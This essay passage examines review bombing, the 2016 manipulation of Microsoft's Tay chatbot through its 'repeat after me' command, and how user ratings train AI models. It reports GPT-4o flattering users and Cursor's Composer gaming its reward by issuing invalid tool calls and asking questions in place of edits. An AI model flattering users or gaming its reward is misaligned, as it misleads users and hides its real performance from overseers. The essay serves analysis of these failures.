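The people in these campaigns cared about something, even if only a rivalry between fans, but businesses also buy ratings from people who have no such motive. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. The seller refunds reviewers who buy the product and post a five-star review, sometimes adding a small commission. The study identified about 1,500 products whose sellers did this. After a seller stopped recruiting, the product's average rating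 usually fell and its share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that many of the products were worse than their ratings had implied.

Paid reviewers don't need a common passion, because money motivates them, and they don't need to know each other. A seller can recruit them one at a time, so the distrust that Madison expected in large plots hardly matters. Each reviewer's main risk is that the seller will not pay the promised refund. A larger, more varied population only gives the seller more people to hire.

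Some fake reviews are meant to hurt a competitor. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier compared hotel ratings on Expedia, where only paying guests could post, with ratings on TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Small, independently owned hotels have the most to gain from cheating, and hotels near them had a larger share of bad reviews on TripAdvisor than on Expedia. No individual review was provably fake, but honest guests would have had little reason to rate those hotels lower on one site than on the other.

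Fake reviews far outnumber the reviews posted in any protest. Trustpilot, a site where consumers rate businesses, said in its 2025 transparency report that it removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, about 7 percent of all the reviews it received. Its software caught nine in ten of the reviews it removed. The total covers only reviews that Trustpilot judged fake, so it omits fakes that went undetected and may include some honest reviews.

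One person can also imitate a protest without paying anybody. In February 2020, the user score of *Kunai*, a small independent game, fell from 8.1 to 1.7 on Metacritic within a day. The developers couldn't think what they had done to offend so many people. The low scores came from a single user who had registered many accounts with new email addresses.

### The campaigns that nobody reports

News coverage makes campaigns seem to work more often than they do, because reporters cover a campaign that embarrasses Sony but not a call to action that attracts twelve votes. Valve, which owns Steam, said it intervened against 44 review bombs in 2019, far more than most people will have read about. That count excludes attempts too small for Valve to notice.

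Research can have the same bias. Coronado-Blázquez (2024), in *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings*, started with 513,250 ratings of PC games released between 1995 and 2023. He flagged a game as a possible target if the critics' average, converted to a ten-point scale, was at least four points above the users'. The 68 flagged games averaged 777 reviews each, compared with 80 for the other 5,152. Hardly any of the flagged games were released before 2010, and the number rose sharply from 2015 and 2016 onward.

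His definition requires the campaign to have moved the score, so failed campaigns cannot appear in the results. *The Last of Us Part II* was not in the data, but the definition would have excluded it too, because its final gap was only 3.6 points after the opposing side had voted. A gap can also arise without a campaign, since critics and players may simply disagree about a game. The higher number of reviews doesn't prove there was a campaign either, because big studios' games attract both more reviews and more anger.

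Coronado-Blázquez trained software to separate ratings of 0 or 1 for the flagged games from other reviews, then examined which words had helped it most. They included company names, words about money and refunds, complaints about remakes of old favorites, and words such as "promise" and "lie", but no political terms. People in this sample of PC games seem to have been angry mostly about what they had bought, so the famous dispute over *The Last of Us Part II* may not be typical.

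Two campaigns against the same game show how much the record of a campaign depends on its outcome. *Hearts of Iron IV*, by the Swedish company Paradox Interactive, lets players rewrite the history of the Second World War. In early 2025, Chinese players learned that an expansion would allow India to form a larger nation with claims on parts of China. They attacked the game and then, as Gamepressure's *Paradox games under fire* describes, Paradox's other titles. WN Hub counted 218 negative reviews for *Stellaris* in five days, 205 for *Crusader Kings III*, and fewer for two others. *Hearts of Iron IV* kept its "very positive" rating, and Paradox had not commented at the time of that count.

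The second campaign began in September 2026, when the moderators of the game's official chat server banned a user whose profile picture showed Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Leaked messages in which moderators linked Atatürk to the Armenian genocide further angered Turkish players. The game received more negative reviews in one day than on any other day since its release in 2016. DonanımHaber's *Paradox-Atatürk krizi büyüyor! Steam yorumları kaldırdı* reports that Steam marked thousands of these reviews as off-topic, a label that normally keeps reviews out of a game's score.

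Paradox responded even though Steam had set many of the players' ratings aside. By September 24 it had put its rules under review, according to Eyüpoğlu's *Hearts of Iron IV'te Atatürk tepkisi Paradox'a geri adım attırdı* (2026). A day later it announced that it would restrict figures born after 1800 (Oyun Günlüğü, *Paradox'tan Atatürk krizinde '1800' tarihli ikinci açıklama!*, 2026). Atatürk was born in 1881, so on its face the new rule would still cover him. The players got a quick answer from the company, but apparently not the one they wanted.

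### Majorities, motives and oppression

None of these campaigns needed a majority. *Helldivers 2* had sold about 12 million copies by the time of the protest, so 200,000 negative reviews came from fewer than one buyer in fifty. *Grand Theft Auto VI* had fewer than one Metacritic review for every thousand copies sold. If the ratings that pulled the Zelda remake from 9.6 down to 8.3 were all zeros, they made up about 14 percent of the total. Madison expected the majority to defeat a minority faction by regular vote, but that didn't protect these scores because most buyers never rated the games.

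A small number of raters can still express the majority's view. Many *Helldivers 2* players who posted nothing would have been glad to avoid the new rule. But no one can tell from the ratings alone whether a silent majority agrees, disagrees or has no opinion, and a developer who reads user feedback faces the same uncertainty.

Madison assumes that the motive exists before people communicate. This fits *Spore* and *Helldivers 2*, where a company's decision gave thousands of buyers the same complaint at once, and they only had to discover that they shared it. It fits the fans of *Grand Theft Auto VI* much less well, because they had no quarrel with Zelda until they saw low scores and guessed who was behind them. With *The Last of Us Part II*, too, the first wave of ratings gave people in the second wave their reason to vote. A public score can create a common motive within hours, even in a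 large and varied population, so online communication may weaken Madison's claims about both motive and opportunity.

Whether the aims were oppressive depends on the case. The *Helldivers 2* players were defending their access to something they had bought, which is close to what Madison called a defensive concert, and the *Spore* protest was similar. The people who gave zeros to *Zelda* misled shoppers and punished a developer for something it hadn't done, which is unfair but too petty to count as oppression. *The Last of Us Part II* is harder to judge, because its opponents included people who disliked the plot, people who wanted fewer gay characters in games, and people who threatened the cast. Unlike a low rating, the threats clearly violated other people's rights, but a campaign to drive a minority out of popular fiction comes closer to Madison's idea of a faction than a low rating alone.

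Few of these campaigners showed the distrust that Madison expected among people with a dishonorable purpose. One reviewer in Coronado-Blázquez's sample wrote, "I'm just here to help that score get lower". The people who gave undeserved tens to *The Last of Us Part II* were just as frank, because they believed they were correcting an injustice. Campaigners faced no penalty for a false rating even when they admitted to it in public, so they had little reason to fear exposure.

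## What happened to Microsoft's Tay?

Review bombing changes a game's score but not the game. In March 2016, Twitter users appeared to change the product itself when they talked to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had designed to learn from conversation. Within a day Tay was praising Hitler, and Microsoft switched it off. The evidence that users taught Tay anything is weak, although many writers have since used Tay as an example of a crowd corrupting an AI system by teaching it.

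### Sixteen hours online

Microsoft released Tay on March 23 on Twitter and the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. The company intended it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and to support research on conversation. The developers built it from public data, which they said they had cleaned and filtered, and from material by improvisational comedians. According to Tay's web page, as quoted in Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, it would get smarter the more people chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you".

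Tay posted its first tweet at 8:14 a.m. Know Your Meme dates the first post about it on /pol/, the 4chan politics board that Hine and colleagues studied, to about 2 p.m. Eastern time. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), whose author searched the board's threads soon afterward, gives 11:00, which matches if the author used Pacific time. On that assumption, the blog reports that at about 7:50 p.m. Eastern a Twitter user discovered that Tay would copy whatever he told it to "repeat after me", and that someone posted instructions on /pol/ five minutes later. Microsoft took Tay offline shortly after midnight. If these times are right, about three quarters of Tay's time online had passed before the instructions appeared on /pol/.

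By then Tay had sent about 96,000 tweets. Microsoft deleted the worst of them, and a week later it reactivated the account by mistake. Tay sent another 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes, many of them telling users that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft later released a more cautious chatbot, Zo, which avoided politics and religion.

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologized on March 25. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), he wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", studied how diverse groups of users responded, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee took full responsibility for what he called a critical oversight but did not identify the vulnerability. The word "vulnerability" suggests a specific flaw, such as the repeat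 command. But he also wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which suggests that Tay had learned from the abuse.

### Copying, replying and learning

Tay could have produced an offensive post in three ways. It could have copied a sentence because a user asked it to. It could have composed a reply from the current conversation, using its existing data and whatever it had stored about that user. Or, in the only case that would be captured feedback, earlier conversations could have changed how it replied to everybody, including people who had never said anything offensive to it.

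Many of Tay's worst posts came from copying users, according to *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (The Verge, 2016), which drew on a search of Tay's tweets. One user got Tay to repeat a white supremacist slogan. Tay also had a built-in game that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, so users sent it pictures of Hitler. It captioned one Nazi leader "swag alert". Users didn't have to teach Tay anything to get this result, because the program could caption a picture without identifying the person in it.

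Other posts were not copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) cites this reply as its example of Tay learning from trolls. However, people were arguing about Hitler and atheism online long before Tay existed, so the association could have come from the public data Microsoft started with. Exploring Possibility Space interprets the reply as the ordinary output of a program that joins phrases from a large body of text without understanding them.

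Tay also called Caitlyn Jenner a hero in one tweet and insulted her for being transgender in another, and nobody had asked it to repeat either remark. If hostile users had changed how Tay responded in general, one would expect its tweets to be more consistent. But Tay might have learned from friendly and hostile users at the same time, so the contradiction does not show whether hostile users changed it.

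The most famous evidence is a set of four tweets that begins with "humans are super cool" and ends with "Hitler was right". Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues write in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2020) that Tay went from liking humans to hating everybody "in minutes", but the time stamps they reproduce show that those two tweets were more than twelve hours apart. Tay sent each of the four tweets to a different person. The paper includes only Tay's half of each exchange, so a reader can't tell whether the other person had asked Tay to repeat the words.

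### Did Tay change for everyone?

Several accounts say that Tay learned from its conversations with users. PromptRiskDB reproduces a case study from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The case study says that users skewed Tay's dataset until Tay repeated their language unprompted to innocent users. Rivas and colleagues write that Tay trained itself on every new conversation. They cite Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), which expressly does not try to explain Tay's inner workings. *Exploring Possibility Space* made a similar claim at first, but withdrew it after a search found no planted text that Tay had later reused.

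There is some evidence on the other side. On March 24 Microsoft told reporters that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected the interactions people were having with it. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) reports that the system was designed to work users' text into its personal replies and its tweets. Tay could have done this without retraining if it stored messages and searched them for suitable replies. One user's insult might then have appeared in another user's conversation. An anonymous commenter on the blog, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, called it a search engine.

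Tay may instead have kept what it learned about each user separate. Its web page promised a more personal experience, and Jezebel's *How Microsoft's teen Twitter bot turned into a racist nightmare* says that Tay would remember details about everyone it spoke with. If a program remembers one user's racist jokes and makes more of them to that user, it has adapted to that user, but nobody has captured what it says to other users.

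Proving capture would require a phrase that was missing from Tay's original data, that some users fed to Tay, and that Tay later sent to a stranger who had not used the phrase. Only Microsoft could check all of this, and it declined to discuss Tay's algorithm with NPR for *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Outsiders mostly have screenshots, and Gizmodo warned at the time that some might be doctored.

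The clearest evidence that Tay's behavior changed across users suggests that Microsoft made the change. Some users had tried persistently to get Tay to support Gamergate, an online movement notorious for harassing women in the video game industry. At one point Tay replied "i think i do". Later it gave different people almost identical replies condemning Gamergate. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) inferred that Tay's staff had intervened. Exploring Possibility Space attributed the replies to a rule against trolling, which would also have come from Microsoft.

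### How coordinated was the attack?

Some of the users were certainly in contact with one another. The /pol/ thread received 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of exchanges with Tay. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* reports that word also spread on 8chan, a similar message board. According to IEEE Spectrum, a post on 4chan encouraged people to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Kumar and colleagues studied this kind of call to action on Reddit.

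A call to action does not show that people followed a plan. In the threads that Exploring Possibility Space examined, users were provoking Tay more or less at random and did not seem to know how it worked. BuzzFeed News describes other people who noticed what Tay could be made to say and joined in. Anyone who saw a screenshot of a successful "repeat after me" on Twitter could copy the method without visiting 4chan. Nobody has published a count of how many of Tay's abusers came from the boards and how many were imitators.

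Microsoft had also made Tay an attractive target by advertising it as having "zero chill". Walker (2016), in the magazine *Reason*, thought that a company that releases such a character should not be shocked by how the public responds.

The users did not need to coordinate, because one person alone could make Tay post a slur. A bad rating has little effect unless others add theirs, but each user who told Tay to "repeat after me" got a screenshot as a reward. The boards spread the trick, and users did not have to trust one another to use it. Tay is therefore a poor test of Madison's difficulty-of-concert premise, even though Microsoft described the episode as a coordinated attack.

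### Should Microsoft have seen it coming?

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft should have anticipated an attack on Tay. They define learning software as any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Its developers can't know in advance how it will behave, so they should expect some users to lead it astray even if they can't predict how. In their view, failing to foresee the particular attack doesn't excuse Microsoft, because it chose to release software whose behavior it couldn't predict.

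They add that people should have monitored Tay closely for at least the first 24 hours and kept offensive posts from reaching the public. The attackers would then not have known whether they had succeeded, and might have concluded that Tay was immune. This monitoring would have been affordable, since Tay sent about 6,000 tweets an hour and, at five seconds each, eight or nine people working at once could have read them all.

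The argument about learning software is less certain to apply, because it assumes that Tay's interactions changed it. If the main problem was a command that copied any text, then Tay had an ordinary defect. Exploring Possibility Space argues that normal quality checks should have caught such a defect before release. Tay would then be a case of careless testing and little evidence of the dangers of learning from the public, though monitoring would have helped either way.

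The public mostly assumed that Tay had learned. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between March 23 and April 6. Some tweets treated Tay as a victim whose behavior reflected society. Others treated it as a threat, often with references to the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy do not report how many tweets expressed each view, so the study doesn't show which was more common.

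They mainly argue that people's beliefs about a technology help determine what they do with it. This applies to Tay's attackers too, since anyone who thought Tay was learning from abuse had a reason to keep abusing it, whether or not it was. A company that tells users its product gets smarter as they talk to it may attract people who want to make it worse.

### XiaoIce and Lee Luda

Lee wrote that XiaoIce, Microsoft's earlier chatbot in China, had some 40 million users and was a great success. Neff and Nagy describe its code as functionally similar to Tay's. The contrast might suggest that American users, or Twitter users, were to blame for Tay. The technology journalist Peter Bright, quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, pointed to the bots' different environments, but only as an intuition.

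The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the users because too much else differed. The two chatbots worked in different languages and drew on different data. XiaoIce ran on Chinese networks such as WeChat, where conversations are less public, so an offensive reply was less likely to become news. In its statement, Microsoft also didn't say whether XiaoIce would repeat text on command. If it would not, its users may have behaved better partly because they had less opportunity to misuse it.

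The startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, in December 2020 and withdrew it about three weeks later, after more than 750,000 people had used it. The case at first seemed similar to Tay's because members of online forums had traded methods for drawing the chatbot into sexual conversations, and it had made hateful remarks about lesbians and other minorities.

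But Scatter Lab had built Luda from private messages collected through its earlier apps. South Korea's privacy regulator, which fined the company over its use of those messages, found that Luda selected its replies from about 100 million of them. Scatter Lab also said it did not feed users' conversations with Luda directly back into the system. The hateful remarks therefore probably came from the old messages, while users' prompts probably drew out the sexual ones. Both could have happened without one user's messages changing Luda's replies to another.

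### From words to ratings

Tay's attackers manipulated it through the messages they sent, and nothing in the public record suggests that ratings played any part. A user who typed a slur after "repeat after me" chose exactly what Tay would post, while someone who presses thumbs down can only reject an answer the model has already written. Tay's users also saw the result within seconds, but people who rate a chatbot's answers do not see the effect of their ratings that quickly.

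Dilution could not have protected Tay either. Most of its 96,000 tweets may have been harmless, but a single screenshot of an offensive one was enough to embarrass Microsoft.

Tay gives developers reason to expect hostile users. People began trying to corrupt it within hours of its release, and when one of them found a trick that worked, five minutes later it had reached a forum full of others who wanted to use it. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed this one. The same people's ability to influence a system that learns from ratings would have depended on how many of them there were, which never mattered with Tay.

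## How do users' reactions reach today's AI models?

OpenAI may use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT to train later versions of the model or to decide whether they are good enough to release. Companies also learn from users who never rate anything, for instance by recording whether those users come back the next day.

### Thumbs and hearts

Almost anyone can rate a chatbot's answer, since ChatGPT has a free version and a rating takes one click. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, while business customers are opted out by default. Even if a user has opted out, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation when that user rates an answer. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also stores the entire conversation when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, according to its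 *Is my data used for model training*.

These rules make the pool smaller than one would expect from the number of users. Excluding business customers removes many people who would have rated honestly but hardly affects an organized bloc, whose members only need personal accounts.

OpenAI combines several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects the model's behavior. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in roughly its first year, so a rating could take weeks or months to have any effect.

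Meta's paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such signal in more detail, the heart that people can attach to an answer from Meta's chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, about 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether an answer would get one. At that rate, a person who gave a heart to every message would supply about as many hearts as a thousand typical users combined, if each sent the same number of messages.

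They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The version with the heaviest weight received 28 percent more hearts than the version with none, or about 280 more per million prompts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent.

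The same version also said goodbye too often. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7 percent to 2.8 percent, and the chatbot sometimes repeated it turn after turn when a user's message was unclear.

Han and colleagues report that users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the reward model learned to give refusals lower scores. The researchers tried filtering out the unsafe examples, but this barely helped, so they kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety score to counteract them. That score might stop users from rewarding dangerous answers, but it would not stop a bloc from rewarding harmless-looking answers that favored one company or politician.

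### Keeping or rejecting code

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, treats a programmer's keystrokes as feedback. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified formula. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

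0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above one in four.

In September 2025, Cursor's Tab model was handling more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28 percent higher. If programmers otherwise worked as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer.

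This kind of feedback partly solves the problem of the silent majority, because satisfied programmers who would never press thumbs up still accept or reject suggestions all day. If a thousand people each made a thousand dishonest choices a day, those choices would make up only a quarter of one percent of Tab's daily requests. These people would also have to accept bad code and reject good code, which would disrupt their own work unless they set up dummy projects or automated the task.

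GitHub, which Microsoft owns, now collects similar data from users of its coding assistant, Copilot. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company has trained on individual users' data since April 24, 2026, unless they opt out. The data include the suggestions that users accept or edit and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but GitHub excludes data from its Business and Enterprise plans. GitHub did not say in the announcement how often it would update its models.

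A setting called Privacy Mode lets Cursor's users choose whether the company can train on their data. When it is off, Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company to train on prompts, code and editor actions. When it is on, the company promises not to train on customers' data, according to the September 2026 version of the policy in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use Privacy Overview*.

### Comparisons and return visits

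Before a general release, OpenAI gives a new version of a model to a small number of users in an A/B test. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company measures in these tests, which includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, usage, and which of two side-by-side answers people prefer. It describes the side-by-side votes as evidence for deciding on a release, not as training data.

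Users are selected for A/B tests at random, so an organized bloc cannot choose to take part, as it can on a public leaderboard that ranks models by votes. The bloc would still have some influence, because if one user in a hundred belonged to it, so would about one in a hundred test participants. For some releases, OpenAI has also planned an earlier opt-in trial, which a bloc could deliberately fill with its members.

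Usage figures affect a model less directly, by influencing what the company tries to build. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The article reports that by April 2025 the company was paying close attention to how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

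By then ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so a campaign would need an enormous number of people to move that figure. It counts everyone who uses the product, so a campaign's members are diluted more than they are in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A company can also use return visits to decide which reactions to reward. Han and colleagues compared three reactions and chose hearts, partly because hearts had the strongest positive correlation with whether a new user was still active in the second week. But people who already liked the chatbot may have given more hearts, so the correlation does not prove that the answers people loved brought them back.

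### How GPT-4o came to flatter its users

OpenAI prepared several candidate versions for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in an A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and thought it flattered users too much. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for such flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. The company gave the A/B results more weight than its staff's doubts and finished releasing HH on April 25.

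Many users complained immediately. One had mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it answered that the idea had potential. On April 27, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

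OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On May 2 it added that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse because it can favor agreeable answers.

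Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. The difference matters when using GPT-4o as evidence about ratings. OpenAI did not report results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had been too flattering, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the version that OpenAI restored. If OpenAI first used the thumbs signal in HH, something else must have caused the earlier flattery. But OpenAI wrote in its first explanation that it already taught its models with signals such as thumbs, so ratings may have contributed to the flattery in both versions.

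The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured users' approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win. Staff who judged the answers by another standard noticed something was wrong. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block a release over bad behavior even if users in an A/B test like the model.

The A/B test and the complaints may have disagreed because they came from different people. Or the same people may have enjoyed one flattering answer but grown tired of them by the end of the week, and a thumbs up records only the first reaction.

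### A new version every five hours

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a much faster system that Cursor uses for Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, uses them to adjust the model, and runs automated tests to check that it has not become much worse. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes.

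In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and the delay before a response by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or the margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable these modest gains are.

During training, Composer also learned two ways to earn reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples could not lower Composer's reward. Composer therefore began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

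The other problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer could lose reward for a risky edit but not for a clarifying question, so it asked more questions and edited less. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and altered the reward before Composer stopped editing much of the code it was supposed to edit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is easier to catch in a live product, because people trying to get their work done notice when a model cheats. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. GPT-4o gives reason to doubt that assumption, since users in the test wanted something that many people soon found objectionable. The assumption is somewhat safer for code, because programmers find out whether it works, though they may still keep code with a security hole they haven't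 noticed.

With such a short cycle, Cursor could correct a bad update within hours, but the members of a bloc could also look for results the same day, and seeing some would encourage them to continue. They might not see any, though. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that it takes large batches of data to make progress.

Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Cursor's Composer for particular organizations, which in Madison's terms would replace one large republic with many small ones. A bloc inside one company could then influence only that company's model, but it might take only a few employees.

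It is unclear whether Cursor still trains this way. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company's May 2026 account of how it trained a later version, does not mention live user reactions. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, but did not say what would happen to live training. By early November, the model menu on Cursor's home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and no longer listed Composer.

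### What the companies do not disclose about filtering

OpenAI, GitHub and Cursor do not say in these documents whether they remove coordinated ratings, give less weight to new accounts, or limit how much one account can contribute. They may do all of these things without disclosing it, since publishing the rules would help people evade them. But outsiders can't assume that such filters exist or check how well any of them work.

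Filtering can also cause problems. Cursor created the problem with broken tool calls by discarding data. A company that discarded every sudden burst of thumbs down as vote brigading would risk discarding honest complaints too. The sudden burst of complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, was justified.

### How pooling replaces concert

Preference training removes much of the need for users with a common taste to act in concert. Suppose a student gives a thumbs up to praise for an essay, and a retiree in another country does the same for praise of a business plan. The two will never meet, but a reward model trained on both ratings can still pick up the praise that the answers share. Each rating counts regardless of what other people do, so in Granovetter's model everyone would have a threshold of zero.

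Pooling ratings can also reveal a preference too slight for anyone to organize around. Suppose 52 percent of raters prefer a flattering answer and 48 percent prefer a plain one. In a hundred ratings, that split would be hard to distinguish from an even one, but in a million it would be unmistakable. Madison expected people in a large republic to have trouble seeing their own strength, but a larger pool of ratings makes a shared preference easier for the developer to measure.

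Training can then exaggerate the preference. In a common simplified model, the reward for the flattering answer exceeds the reward for the plain one by the natural logarithm of 52/48, or about 0.08. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, training changes the odds of flattery to

*e*^(0.08/β)

where β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the original model. With β at 0.1, the trained model flatters 69 percent of the time. With β at 0.02, it does so 98 percent of the time, and the 48 percent who wanted plain answers hardly ever get them. The raters are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of penalty determines how much a narrow majority gets its way.

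Han and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for pooling than the GPT-4o case, because their three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. Users who had not coordinated made the chatbot more cheerful for strangers. They also made it say goodbye too often, which probably none of them wanted. Pooled ratings can therefore change a model through an accidental pattern as well as through a shared motive.

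GPT-4o users who enjoyed agreeable answers were not a faction in Madison's sense, because they were not trying to violate anyone's rights and had no plan to conceal. Even so, a mild preference among many people could harm a few. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of these cases. The cases do not establish how often flattery causes such harm, but they suggest why it would matter if ratings made a chatbot more agreeable to everyone.

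The variety of motives that Madison relied on also gives less protection here. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, from many cultures, but that variety does little to counter a taste that people in most of those cultures share. Variety should help more against aims that divide people. If debtors reward answers that favor canceling debts and creditors mark the same answers down, their ratings will at least partly offset each other.

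Pooled feedback cannot serve every aim. A group that wants a model to recommend an obscure company can't rely on ordinary users, because few of them will ever ask about it. Its members would have to agree on what to ask and how to rate the answers, so they would face the difficulty of concert Madison described, although experiments suggest that the group need not be large. A thumbs up also can't express a demand. People who liked GPT-4o could reward its warmth by rating its answers, but those who later wanted OpenAI to keep the model had to campaign for it.

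## How large must an organized group be to move a pooled score?

Suppose 10,000 people have rated a product and their ratings average 8 out of 10. If an organized bloc adds 1,000 zeros, the average falls to about 7.3, because the same 80,000 points are now spread over 11,000 ratings. If a million people had rated the product, the bloc would need 100,000 zeros to lower the average as much. The drop depends on the bloc's share of the ratings, so a larger pool helps only by making that share harder to reach.

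The effect also depends on how far the bloc's rating is from the existing average. A thousand tens would raise the same average only to about 8.2, because a ten is two points above it while a zero is eight points below. This gives protesters a reason to exaggerate, because someone who thinks the product deserves a 4 can lower the average twice as much by giving it a 0.

### Turnout

Imagine a chatbot with a million users, of whom 5,000 belong to a bloc. Every member of the bloc rates a certain kind of answer, but only 1 percent of the other users do. Those others supply about 10,000 ratings, so the bloc casts a third of the total although it has only 0.5 percent of the users. In general, if a bloc makes up a share *b* of the users, and a share *t* of everyone else rates, the bloc's share of the ratings is

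*b* / (*b* + *t*(1 − *b*))

The bloc's share of the ratings would fall to about 5 percent if 10 percent of the other users rated, and to 1 percent if half of them did. If only one in a thousand did, the bloc would cast five-sixths of the ratings.

Even a very popular product may have few ratings on a particular subject. If 2,000 of the million users ask about restaurants in one small town, and 1 percent of them rate the answer, there will be 20 ratings. Forty organized raters would outnumber the honest ones two to one. The other 998,000 users would not affect the score because they didn't ask about the town.

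### Penrose's resolute bloc

Luther Martin of Maryland, Madison's colleague at the Constitutional Convention, feared that each large state's representatives would vote as a bloc and have more power than their numbers justified. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, think he was the first person to try to measure voting power. This bloc voting didn't happen because party, region and economic interest divided the representatives more than state loyalty united them, as Madison's argument about the variety of interests would have predicted.

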